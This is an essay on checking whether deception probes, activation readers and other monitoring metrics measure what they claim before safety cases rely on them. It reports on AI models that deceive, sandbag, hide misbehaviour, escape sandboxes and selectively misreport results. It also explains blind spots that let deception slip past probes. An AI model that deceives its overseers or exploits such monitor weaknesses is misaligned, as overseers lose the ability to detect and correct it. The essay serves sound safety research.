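# How to validate interpretability and monitoring metrics before safety cases rely on them

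## What a safety case needs from an internal metric

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Companies in nuclear power and aviation have written them for decades, and AI developers have begun to write them for their most capable models. Some of the evidence these developers would like to use comes from internal metrics. An internal metric is a number computed from the model's internal state, or from the reasoning it writes before it acts, that people read as a sign of something like deception or harmful intent. More than once, researchers have found such a number convincing and then got much the same number from a system in which there was nothing to find. A developer who wants to use an internal metric in a safety case therefore has to show first that the metric measures what it appears to measure.

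### Claim, argument and evidence

The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on applying the method to AI. Assurance in industries such as energy and transport had traditionally meant following design rules. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) attribute the move to safety cases to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics complained that following rules gave developers little reason to look for the hazards of their own systems. In a safety case, reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. The argument must also concern an outcome, so it isn't enough to show that the developer used the best available tests.

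Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into an objective, arguments, evidence and a scope, and they sketch one for a model that anyone with a free account can use. The objective is to keep the chance of the model causing an event with a thousand or more deaths below one in ten million a year. The argument is that the model couldn't cause one even if it tried, because it lacks certain capabilities it would need. The evidence is evaluation reports and the findings of outside red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses). The scope covers the model with its current safeguards, plus a margin for about a year of improvement in the software around it. After that, the developer has to write a new case.

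The argument is the easiest part of a safety case to skip. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) defines it as a rule that bridges the gap between the evidence and the claim. A test result supports a claim only if someone can explain why that kind of result makes the claim more likely. An unvalidated metric does harm here because its name seems to provide that explanation. If a metric is called a "deception score", hardly anyone asks why a low score is evidence that the model is honest. Buhl and colleagues note an old complaint that safety cases give false assurance, which a poorly understood metric with a good name could easily create.

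The developer of a weak model may never need an internal metric, because it can argue that the model couldn't do the harm. Once a model is capable enough, the developer has to argue that safeguards would catch it or that it wouldn't attempt the harm. In 2024 Roger Grosse of Anthropic sketched three such arguments for models with sophisticated strategic abilities, one of them based on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. The sketches were not company policy, and *Anthropic three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components*, which discusses them, quotes Grosse's judgment that none fully succeeds against the risk of sabotage.

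In Grosse's interpretability sketch, the internal metric is how often "features of high concern" fire. The developer first finds these features, which are internal patterns that stand for something like an intent to carry out a harmful plan. If they fire more than a handful of times in deployment, the developer withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one. The researcher Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill asked how anyone would find such features. They must almost never fire on benign text, or the developer would have to withdraw every model. But automatic labelling currently needs examples of a feature firing.

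Under this scheme, the developer's evidence would mostly be that the features did not fire. The developer would infer from this that the model had no harmful plans. That inference holds only if the features would have fired had there been a plan, and no amount of deployment in which the features stay inactive can establish that. Most uses of an internal metric in a safety case rely on the same kind of inference, so a missed case damages the argument far more than a false alarm.

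Developers have moved beyond sketching safety cases. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4. The report took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and set out nine pathways to catastrophic harm in 60 pages. Bowman writes that current models can already do many frightening things if nobody monitors them, so the quality of the monitoring matters.

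### Kinds of internal metric

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector for the token, called an activation, which is often thousands of numbers long. These activations must contain whatever the model has inferred from the text so far, including things it never writes, but people can't interpret them just by looking at the numbers.

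The simplest tool for reading activations is a probe, a small classifier trained to pick out one property. A researcher gathers activations from examples labelled "deceptive" and "honest", then fits a weight vector *w* and a constant *b* so that *w · h + b* is high when the activation *h* comes from a "deceptive" example and low when it comes from an "honest" one. Some probes are more elaborate, but all take little extra compute to run because the model computes the activations anyway.

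A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained without labels. It learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each activation as a sum of a few of them: *h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …*, with nearly all the coefficients *a* at zero. Researchers hope that each direction *d* stands for one recognisable thing. A person or another model then names each direction by looking at the text on which it is most active, so human judgement comes in after training, whereas a probe needs it before. Shone and Dunlap (2026) point out in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that most detection tools need either a dictionary or labelled examples. They tried single neurons, which need neither, and found that these usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labels.

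Activation readers turn an activation into sentences. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a reader in which one copy of the model describes an activation and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for accurate reconstruction. The reader generates hundreds of tokens per activation, so running it on every token of a long transcript takes too much compute. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* describes a related reader that answers questions about activations. Researchers used it to extract the secret word from a model trained to play Taboo, a game in which the player hints at a word without saying it.

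The last kind needs no access to activations. Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer or act, and a second model can read it for signs of intent to misbehave. Korbak and colleagues recommend such monitoring in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), while calling it imperfect and possibly fragile. The practice is already common. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes how one frontier model typically reviews another's actions and reasoning text. A black-box monitor receives only text and actions, while a white-box monitor also receives activations. Monitorability is how well a monitor can determine what the model is doing from the information it receives.

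Models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which gives developers a new reason to want white-box monitors. Anthropic's interpretability team cited this on 3 December 2026 as one reason for changing its priorities. The team had long aimed at a full account of the mechanisms of neural networks, but it now puts more effort into work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Claude and other systems have aimed cyber exploits at real people and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and part of the team's work is to help investigators find out what the model was "thinking" in such incidents. Tools that translate activations into text already underlie some of the monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but the team says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

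### Scores about the model, scores about the tool

Interpretability and monitoring research produces two kinds of score, which people often confuse. One kind describes the model, such as a score of 0.93 for deception in a response. The other describes the quality of the tool, such as a rating of 90% for an autoencoder's interpretability. A safety case needs the first kind, but researchers more often have the second because they can compute it without knowing what the model intends.

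Anthropic's natural language autoencoders come with both. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, measure the round trip by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (mean squared error of the rebuilt activation) / (mean squared distance of activations from their average)

A reader that always produced the average activation would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The published readers score 0.6 to 0.8. This score measures the quality of the reader, and a separate figure describes the model. On 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems used to measure capability, the readers' text indicated that Claude suspected a test. The share was under 1% in real conversations from users who had agreed to the use of their data.

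An FVE of 0.8 provides only limited support for the 26%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that nothing in the training objective requires the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. They keep it readable mainly by first training both copies on ordinary summaries. The readers' descriptions also contain invented details. One quoted a phrase about a white jacket from a text that contained no such phrase. A researcher can catch that error by checking the text, but has nothing to check when the invented detail concerns the model's private suspicions. Anthropic reads the descriptions for recurring themes and seeks confirmation by independent methods.

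Reconstruction could not test the 26% itself, and the researchers could not compare the figure with the truth, since nobody can observe what the model believes. They instead checked whether it changed as expected. It was higher on test transcripts than on real traffic, and it fell when they rewrote the tests to look more realistic. This is the right kind of evidence because it bears on the score about the model, but it isn't conclusive. A reader that responded only to how artificial the text looked would produce the same pattern, whether or not the model suspected anything.

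A high interpretability score for a sparse autoencoder (SAE) also doesn't show that the feature a safety case relies on is labelled correctly. "90% interpretable" might mean that judges could match descriptions to nine in ten of the directions they sampled. The direction labelled "deception" could be among those they failed to match, or they could have matched it even though it fires on stories about con men rather than on deception by the model. Quality scores need validation too, because a tool can score well for reasons unrelated to understanding the model.

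### A deception probe

Suppose a developer uses its newest model internally as an agent that writes code and runs experiments. The safety case includes the claim "we would notice if the model deceived us during internal use", and the main evidence is a deception probe. Engineers collected responses labelled deceptive or honest, recorded the model's activations at a middle layer, fitted a probe to them and averaged its output over the tokens of each response.

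The example is hypothetical but plausible. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes probes trained on a large, varied dataset to detect "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false. On SHADE-Arena, a set of long tasks in which an agent may pursue a hidden harmful goal, the strongest probe outperformed black-box monitors that cost orders of magnitude more to run.

A probe produces a score, and someone has to choose a threshold above which a response goes to a reviewer. Imagine that the developer tries its probe on 10,000 responses, 100 of them deceptive, and gets these counts at its chosen threshold:

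| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Honest | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of real cases caught, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases flagged, here 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. The base rate is the share of all traffic made up of real cases, here 1%. Only 80 of the 278 flags are correct, about 29%. That proportion depends on the base rate as much as on the probe. Lowering the threshold would raise both recall and the false positive rate.

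Papers often report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the chance that a detector gives a random deceptive response a higher score than a random honest one, so guessing gets 0.5 and perfect separation gets 1. A high AUROC can hide a blind spot. Suppose 80 of 100 deceptive responses outscore every honest one, while the other 20 have the same distribution of scores as the honest ones. The AUROC is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90, even though the detector cannot distinguish a fifth of the deceptive responses from honest ones at any threshold.

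For the probe to support the developer's claim, a good deal has to be true. Working inward from the claim:

1. The probe runs wherever the model works, and people act on its flags. "We would notice" is a statement about a company as well as a classifier. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose claims about internal monitoring for independent evaluators to test, and the first is simply that monitors cover every internal deployment.

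2. Recall is high enough at a threshold whose false alarms the reviewers can handle. What counts as enough depends on the threat. If the model lies often and the probe's misses are independent, 80% recall gives a better than 99.9% chance of catching at least one lie in five. If the misses are all lies of one kind, the model can repeat that kind indefinitely. And if a single deception does the harm, the developer has a one-in-five chance of missing it.

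3. The result carries over from the test set to the work. A probe fitted on short answers from a model under instructions to lie may behave differently on a six-hour coding session in which nobody asked for a lie.

4. It goes on holding as the model changes. Each round of training can move the directions that the probe relies on, and training against the probe's own flags could teach the model to deceive in ways that don't trigger it. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* warns that nobody routinely tracks many of the properties on which oversight depends, so some of the loss could go unnoticed.

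5. The probe adds something to what the developer would know without it. If a model reading the transcript catches the same cases, the probe may still be worth having because it is cheap, but the developer can't count it as a second line of defence.

6. The labels in the test set are right. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers currently lack examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that the workarounds proposed so far seem insufficient alone. Every count in the table above takes such labels for granted.

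7. The score follows deception, in the sense that the claim requires, and not something that tends to accompany it, such as role-play, a sensitive topic or the mere mention of lying. Even a flawless detector of knowing falsehoods would fall short here. An agent that runs an experiment four times and reports only the three runs that worked may not have written a single false sentence.

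## Whether a score measures what its name says

Engineers can't directly observe deceptive intent in a vector of activations. Psychologists have long had the same problem with anxiety and intelligence, so they give people a test and name the score after the trait they want to measure. Construct validity is the degree to which the score measures that trait, and a high score, or even an accurate one, doesn't establish it.

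### An idea from psychological testing

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explained construct validity, an idea from an American Psychological Association committee on which they both served. They used "construct" to mean an attribute that a psychologist supposes people have and expects to affect their test performance. Some tests don't need a construct. An employer who gives applicants a block puzzle may care only whether the score predicts good work, which he can check later. Construct validity becomes an issue when there is no outcome that people would accept as the definition of what the test measures.

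Their main example is a score that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. The score needs no further defence as a predictor of sweating. But if someone claims that it measures proneness to anxiety, they have to consider other interpretations. For example, it might measure academic ambition, if ambitious students sweat when they fail. The psychologist therefore collects more evidence, and finds that the score also correlates with friends' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with how badly electric shocks disrupt a person's thinking (0.55), but hardly at all with social class or career aims. A measure of ambition should correlate with career aims, so the anxiety interpretation looks much more plausible.

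Psychologists have names for the different kinds of evidence in such an argument:

- Content validity: the test covers all the important aspects of the construct.
- Convergent validity: the score agrees with other measures of the same thing, preferably ones that work differently.
- Discriminant validity: the score does not respond to other things, including things that usually accompany the construct.
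- Criterion validity: the score agrees with some outcome or independent judgement that people already accept.
- Predictive validity: the same, where the outcome comes later.

Cronbach and Meehl describe two problems with validating a test, and both also arise when measuring deception. First, the criterion may be no better than the test. They imagine a psychiatrist who rates a patient as "rigid" partly because the man straightened a desk blotter. If a test disagrees with this psychiatrist, it isn't obvious that the test is wrong. Second, people who use a word differently can't rely on the same validation. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and a colleague includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can convince the colleague that a test works and the first psychologist that it doesn't.

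Validity also comes in degrees, and researchers can sometimes put rough bounds on it. Suppose that creativity is defined as unrelated to knowledge, and that a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 16% (0.40 squared) of the creativity test's reliable variance is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, then 36% (0.60 squared) is a tentative lower bound on the relevant share. Cronbach and Meehl conclude that the relevant share is between 36% and 84%. Papers on probes almost never include such an estimate.

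### Benchmarks for language models

AI researchers have recently begun to apply these standards to benchmarks, the question sets they use to compare models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models, selected from 46,114 papers at six leading conferences through 2024. Twenty-nine experts coded how each paper defined and measured its subject. About 78% of the papers gave a definition, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53% offered any evidence of construct validity. These percentages are approximate because reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately.

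One of their examples is a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a benchmark that reuses the questions doesn't test how well a model handles awkward numbers. This is a failure of content validity, and the benchmark's developers could easily miss it because every question is a real mathematics question with a correct answer.

Agreement between tests can also mislead. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined statistical models that infer a few underlying capabilities from many benchmark scores. The standard method from psychology produced one dominant factor, which looks like general ability but appears to be mostly a proxy for model size. Two deception detectors could likewise agree only because their developers trained both on models that had been told to lie.

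Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that researchers should write down a theory before they write a benchmark. A nomological network is Cronbach and Meehl's term for a set of stated relations between a construct, other constructs and observable things. In a network for reasoning, for example, reasoning might be positively related to working memory and unrelated to emotional intelligence. The researcher then builds tests for narrow tasks, checks whether the scores relate to each other as the theory implies, and resolves any conflict by revising either the tests or the theory. The data can't determine which to revise, but Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first.

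He prefers this approach to the causal and inferential accounts. Under the causal account, a test is valid only if the construct exists in the system and differences in it cause differences in the score. Freiesleben thinks this standard is too demanding for language models, because interpretability research has mostly found mechanisms for narrow things such as addition or the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge. Under the inferential account, validity depends on whether the evidence justifies a particular interpretation and use of the score. He thinks this account gives too little detail about what the construct is.

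His subject is capabilities. For internal metrics, the rivals look more attractive, because a safety case is already an argument from scores to a particular use, and a developer who reads activations hopes to find a cause. But both rivals still need someone to state what deception is. Even a modest network of predictions would help. Deception should be more common when a model gains from someone's false belief, mostly stop when the listener already knows the truth, occur alongside other acts of concealment, and not depend on the topic. A developer who can't commit to a list like this will have trouble saying what result would show that its probe measures something else.

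### Questions for the deception probe

A reviewer could turn each kind of validity into a question for the developer in the earlier example, whose safety case relies on a probe to detect a coding agent's deception.

| Validity | Question about the probe | Bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the test examples cover the kinds of deception that the safety case is about? | All are short false answers, and none is a report that leaves out a failed run |
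| Convergent | Does the score agree with methods that work differently? | It agrees only with another probe fitted to the same labels |
| Discriminant | Does the score stay the same when topic, tone or obedience changes but honesty doesn't? | Honest answers about fraud score high |
| Criterion | Does the score match cases that investigators established independently? | Investigators found the cases by using the probe |
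| Predictive | Do high scores early in a task predict concealment that people find later? | Follow-up finds no more concealment in high-scoring sessions |

Researchers have the most evidence on the discriminant question. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) explains why accuracy can't answer it. Suppose a probe computes *T* + 0.5*N*, where *T* is 1 when the concept is present and 0 otherwise, and *N* is 1 when some nuisance that often accompanies the concept is present and 0 otherwise. Positive cases then score 1 or 1.5, and negative cases score 0 or 0.5. Every positive case outranks every negative case, so the AUROC is a perfect 1, yet the score changes by 0.5 whenever the nuisance appears or disappears.

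Klein then measured the effect in real probes. He trained many probes on two open models, using data in which the concept and the nuisance matched 90% of the time, and edited texts so that only the nuisance changed. One set of probes scored the customer's opinion of the service in restaurant reviews. For one model, among probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best, rewriting only the opinion of the food moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service. For the other model, the range was 25% to 63%. When Klein removed the correlation from the training data, the systematic shift mostly disappeared. The models are fairly small and the concepts are much simpler than deception, but the mechanism doesn't depend on model size or the simplicity of the concept, and many other features tend to occur alongside deception.

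von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found such a companion in published lie probes. They gave a model a question such as "What is 7+6?" with an instruction to answer in square brackets, and compared the probes' scores on "(13)", which is true but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is false but follows it. On Llama 3.3 70B, every earlier probe except one had an AUROC below 0.5, and most were below 0.2, so they usually rated the wrong answer as more truthful. The exception ranked answers backwards on other tests. A deception probe like this is partly a detector of disobedience. An agent that lied while following its formatting instructions to the letter could look honest.

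The same researchers trained a new probe on examples that included instructions to give the wrong answer, and it passed this test and two similar ones perfectly. They note that this is unsurprising, since they designed the data to break those correlations. The probe also did best on a separate role-play test, which is better evidence. But an older probe passed all three tests on another model and still scored 0.171 on the role-play test, so there are probably confounders that nobody has identified yet, and discriminant tests can't rule those out.

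### Why deception is hard to label

All of these tests need trustworthy labels, and labels for deception may not be trustworthy. Smith and colleagues consider only strategic deception, which they define as systematic attempts to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome. They chose this focus because a developer can measure a chatbot's flattery and train it away, whereas a strategic deceiver may try to defeat the measurement. Three ambiguities make it hard to tell whether a given transcript shows strategic deception.

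Behaviour can mislead without being strategic. A stick insect fools predators with its body. A dog may learn that whining at the door gets it into the garden, without any idea that its owner now believes it needs the toilet. A poker player, however, bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent think. Smith and colleagues apply this distinction to a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. The reward favoured applicants of certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality, so the model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It might have planned to get past the monitor, or it might have picked up a habit of phrasing. To find out which, a researcher would have to change what the model believes about the monitor and see whether the summaries change. The equivalent test for the dog is whether it keeps whining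 when its owner is plainly sceptical.

An honesty benchmark may also mistake role-play for dishonesty. In one example from the benchmark MASK, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who has covered up a security incident, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied in the style of a thriller, describing its own posture and steady voice before assuring the President that all was well. MASK would label the reply dishonest, but the model may have been writing fiction, and a novelist who writes a liar's dialogue isn't trying to fool the reader. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would probably write such prompts, it often named AI safety researchers, which it rarely did for a control set of prompts from real applications. The question may have made the artificiality more obvious, so this doesn't prove how Gemini understood the situation when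 it replied to the President.

The third ambiguity is that a prompt may change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini then claimed to be Qwen, and they found it very hard to talk the model out of the claim under normal circumstances. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have this effect. They think the first prompt changed Gemini's belief about its identity, which would make the claim false but honest. A researcher who had established in an ordinary conversation that Gemini "knows" it is Gemini would have labelled the claim a lie.

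Labels like these can badly distort an error rate. The developer's probe flagged 80 of 100 responses labelled deceptive. Suppose 70 of the 100 were role-play and the probe flagged all of them. It would then have flagged only 10 of the 30 real deceptions, so its recall on real deceptions would be 33%, not 80%.

Attributing beliefs is itself difficult. Smith and colleagues take the pragmatic view that a system has a belief to the extent that people can predict its behaviour by assuming it does. This works fairly well with animals because their goals are mostly known. For example, a dog that wants food and goes to the cupboard probably believes there is food in it. With a language model, both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain. A chatbot also only produces text, so it takes no separate actions that could contradict its words.

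### Five ways around the problem

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds, each of which helps to some extent.

The first approach is to look for statements the model knows are false, regardless of its intent. These are much easier to elicit than strategic deception, and a strategic deceiver will often need to make some. But this approach still requires determining what the model believes. If developers train a model to give wrong answers after a trigger phrase, it may know that the answers are wrong, or it may have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right. Role-play is just as hard to classify, because it isn't clear that a line of fiction should count as false.

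Researchers could instead take labels from the chain of thought. When a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label is fairly certain. But any deception the model doesn't write about is then labeled "honest", and every example labeled deceptive contains talk of deceiving. Such a test set can't distinguish a deception detector from a detector of words about deception. In 2025 Smith and colleagues could reasonably add that the most sophisticated known examples relied on written reasoning. Models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so labels taken from the chain of thought have become less reliable.

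Fine-tuning might give a model a known belief, for example by training it on many synthetic documents that treat an invented fact as true. This doesn't always work, especially when the fact is implausible, so the researcher has to check whether the model believes it, which is no easier than checking for any other belief.

Another approach is to study deception "in the wild". An agent that edits files and runs commands leaves evidence beyond its words, so if it deletes a log and then denies doing so, the contradiction is informative. Researchers have more cases to study than they did in 2025, since agents have now escaped sandboxes and tried to mislead people in the real incidents that *Telling FIBS* mentions. But natural cases also have many more possible explanations, and each case requires an investigation.

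The last workaround is to train detectors on simple deception and hope that they generalise. Smith and colleagues say that nobody can currently test whether this has worked, though they don't claim that it will fail. Without such a test, a company won't pause a deployment because of a detector's output.

I would put slightly more weight on this option than they do, for a reason that is already in Cronbach and Meehl.

 

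People first judged thermometers by touch. They stopped once thermometers had proved more consistent than touch, the readings had agreed with melting points and gas pressures, and a theory of heat had explained why the instrument worked. A deception detector that starts from doubtful labels could likewise become more trustworthy than those labels, but only if its scores agreed with a body of other facts about when and why models deceive. Researchers have established few such facts so far.

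### Narrowing the claim to lies

Many researchers have responded to these difficulties by choosing a narrower construct. Kretschmar and colleagues did so in 2025 with Liars' Bench, a dataset that labels replies as lies or honest according to what the model itself believes. In the part of the dataset that uses instructed deception, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), a reply counts as a lie if the prompt told the model to deceive and the model gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. *Telling FIBS* uses a similar notion of a knowing falsehood and accepts evidence of belief from the context, neutral questioning or the model's training.

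Researchers can label a model's answers using a procedure that others can repeat, without having to decide what the model's goals are. They ask a question neutrally, keep it if the model answers correctly, then add a reason to lie and check whether the answer changes.

The procedure still assumes that the belief survives the change of prompt, and the Qwen example calls that into question. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) counts a statement as a lie only if the model holds the contrary belief in the same context, and notes that some earlier work, including Liars' Bench, accepts a belief held in any context. It also reports mislabelled examples in one of the Liars' Bench settings. Researchers also disagree about role-play. Cooney and colleagues allow that a model playing a part may sincerely adopt the false belief, in which case it isn't lying. Von Klinski and colleagues measure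 lies against what the default assistant would say, because the user receives the same misinformation either way. By their definition, a model playing a flat-earther lies when it denies that the Earth is round. Both definitions are defensible, but flagging the flat-earther is a success under one and possibly a false alarm under the other. A safety case that cites a "lie detector" therefore has to specify which definition it uses.

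With the narrower construct, the developer can claim roughly that "we would notice if the model told us something that it believes to be false", and only for the kinds of statement in the test set. The developer can't claim that "we would notice if the model deceived us", because a model can deceive with true statements, as the agent that reports three runs out of four does. The developer also can't conclude that the model isn't scheming, because a model with a hidden plan may never need to state a falsehood.

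Smith and colleagues suggest questioning the agent, which can recover part of the loss. If someone asks whether it left any experiments out of the report, an honest answer reveals the fourth run, and a denial is a false statement that a lie detector can in principle catch. This works only if someone asks about the right thing, so the safety case would have to list the questions and explain why they cover the omissions that could do harm.

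How much it matters whether a score measures what its name says depends on how the score is used. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that lie detectors will be one useful tool among many in an audit, from a strong hope, that they will support claims such as "the model does not believe it has this goal, with at least 95% probability". Under the weak hope, a lie detector that responds to general misbehaviour can still be worth running. A safety case that treats the absence of flags as evidence needs a detector that comes close to fulfilling the strong hope, which Cooney and colleagues consider well out of reach of current methods.

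### Model organisms as a source of labels

A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw, so that they can test detectors on it. The researchers can label the behaviour they trained with certainty, but not the internal state that produces it. A model that has learned to say the sky is green might still believe it is blue, might have come to believe it is green, or might produce the sentence as a reflex.

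Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open-weight model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. One set underperforms on tests unless the prompt contains a password, and its developers wrote that the models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging" (deliberately underperforming). If a detector doesn't flag such a model, that could be a miss or a correct result.

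Cooney and colleagues then built 13 organisms with better evidence of belief. Some assume that the user is a woman, say so in their chain of thought and deny it when the user asks. To check that the belief went beyond the training examples, the researchers set tasks that depend on it indirectly, such as translating "I went to the bakery" into French, where the past participle shows the speaker's gender. Across the male and female versions, the organisms built on the newer of two base models assumed the intended gender in 78% of such cases. The male version in Liars' Bench did so in 49%. Even a perfect organism wouldn't reach 100%, because the belief is relevant to these tasks but they don't require the organism to use it.

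Detectors that had done well on prompted lies did much worse on these organisms. For one existing probe, median balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed) fell from 0.85 to 0.52, where 0.5 is guessing. A model reading the chain of thought scored 0.82, but it had an unfair advantage because Cooney and colleagues had kept only examples in which the chain of thought revealed the belief. Some such advantage is hard to avoid, because researchers must detect the contrary belief somehow before they can label a statement as a lie. Lies that no method can detect therefore never get into the test set, so recall on organisms could easily overstate how many of the lies that matter most a detector would catch.

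It's also unclear how closely model organisms resemble models that become deceptive by accident. Cooney and colleagues made theirs by writing a prompt that describes the hidden behaviour, collecting responses, and training the model to give similar responses without the prompt. The resulting model probably still somewhat resembles one that is following instructions, whereas lying in a deployed model might arise at any stage of training.

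This 2026 paper builds on earlier work reporting that narrow fine-tuning leaves traces in a model's activations, which auditors can use to partly work out what the training was for. A white-box detector might pick up those traces instead of the deception, and a model that had become deceptive in some other way wouldn't have them. The paper also cites a finding that interpretability results on model organisms depend strongly and unpredictably on the training recipe. It proposes checking how natural a model organism's activations look before relying on that organism.

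Making a test model more realistic can make it harder to label correctly. *AuditBench* (2026) is a collection of models with hidden behaviours. Its developers trained the models not to confess, because models that confess freely are trivial to catch and make poor stand-ins for concealed misalignment. But a confession is one of the simplest ways to confirm that a model knows what it is doing. Smith and colleagues suggest using beliefs that affect a model's behaviour even when it won't admit to them, such as its belief about the user's gender in the French translation. That restricts researchers to a fairly narrow set of beliefs, and it isn't obvious that the set includes an intention to deceive a developer about an experiment.

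## Randomisation tests, from saliency maps to probes

Reliable labels for deception are scarce, but researchers can run a randomised control without them. They repeat the analysis on a system they know lacks what they are looking for, such as a network with random weights. If the result is much the same as for the real system, the original result was poor evidence that the real system has it. The best-known early example of this test in interpretability involves pictures called saliency maps.

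### Saliency maps

A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier's decision. The simplest kind uses a gradient. If a classifier gives an image *x* the score *S(x)* for "bird", then ∂*S*/∂*xᵢ* is how fast the score changes as pixel *i* gets brighter. A plot of this for every pixel tends to look like static, so researchers invented variants:

- Guided Backprop calculates the gradient backwards through the network as usual, but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU (a unit that outputs zero when its input is negative).
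- GradCAM uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer, which gives a coarse heat map. Guided GradCAM multiplies that by the Guided Backprop map to add detail.
- Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies the total by the difference between the two images.

People often judged these methods by eye. If a map outlined the bird, it seemed to show that the classifier had used the bird.

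In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests that don't depend on how the maps look. In the first, they replaced the weights of Inception v3, a classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection, with random numbers in 17 steps, working from the output back to the input. After each step, they made the maps again and compared them with the originals. Randomising the weights destroys what the classifier has learned, so a map that explains the classifier ought to change a lot.

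For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it matched more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network can only memorise the labels, so it does no better than guessing on new images. They compare this to assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. If an explanation of the diagnosis stays the same after the shuffling, it doesn't explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

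They measured the similarity of two maps in four ways. Two were rank correlations, which compare how the maps order the pixels by importance. One kept the sign of each pixel's value, and the other ignored it. The third was SSIM, which compares the structure of two images, and the fourth compared the directions of edges in the two maps.

Plain gradients and GradCAM passed. Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps hardly changed, however many layers were randomised. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The bird was still visible after many steps, and the correlation with the original map stayed high when signs were ignored, but it fell to zero almost immediately when signs were included. This happens because the method multiplies the gradients by the image, so the bird remains visible even when the gradients are random.

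Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a classical program that marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no classifier and no training data, yet its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps. A viewer who expects the classifier to use an object's outline sees the outline highlighted and is satisfied with the map. Even a one-layer network with a random filter can produce a saliency map that highlights edges, because its gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. That pattern is constant across a uniform patch and changes at an edge.

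### Objections to the saliency tests

The first objection was to how the similarity between maps was measured. *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018) replied to an earlier version of the work, which had found integrated gradients insensitive to randomisation on images of handwritten digits. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical digit image are black, and with a black starting image the method gives every black pixel a score of exactly zero, whatever the network. Two maps therefore tie on most of their pixels, which pushes the rank correlation close to 1. When Sundararajan and Taly left those pixels out, randomising the output layer lowered the correlation to about 0.4. Two maps made by multiplying the same digit by random numbers had roughly the same correlation (0.42), so the remaining similarity was not evidence about the network. Anyone who runs a randomised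 control needs to know how similar two unrelated results would look.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task confounds the first test. In a digit image, the digit is the only object. A good map for a trained network should highlight it, but an untrained network may also respond mainly to the digit, in which case a good map for *that* network looks the same. They therefore define the effect of the model across tasks:

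Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · Pr(t | x)

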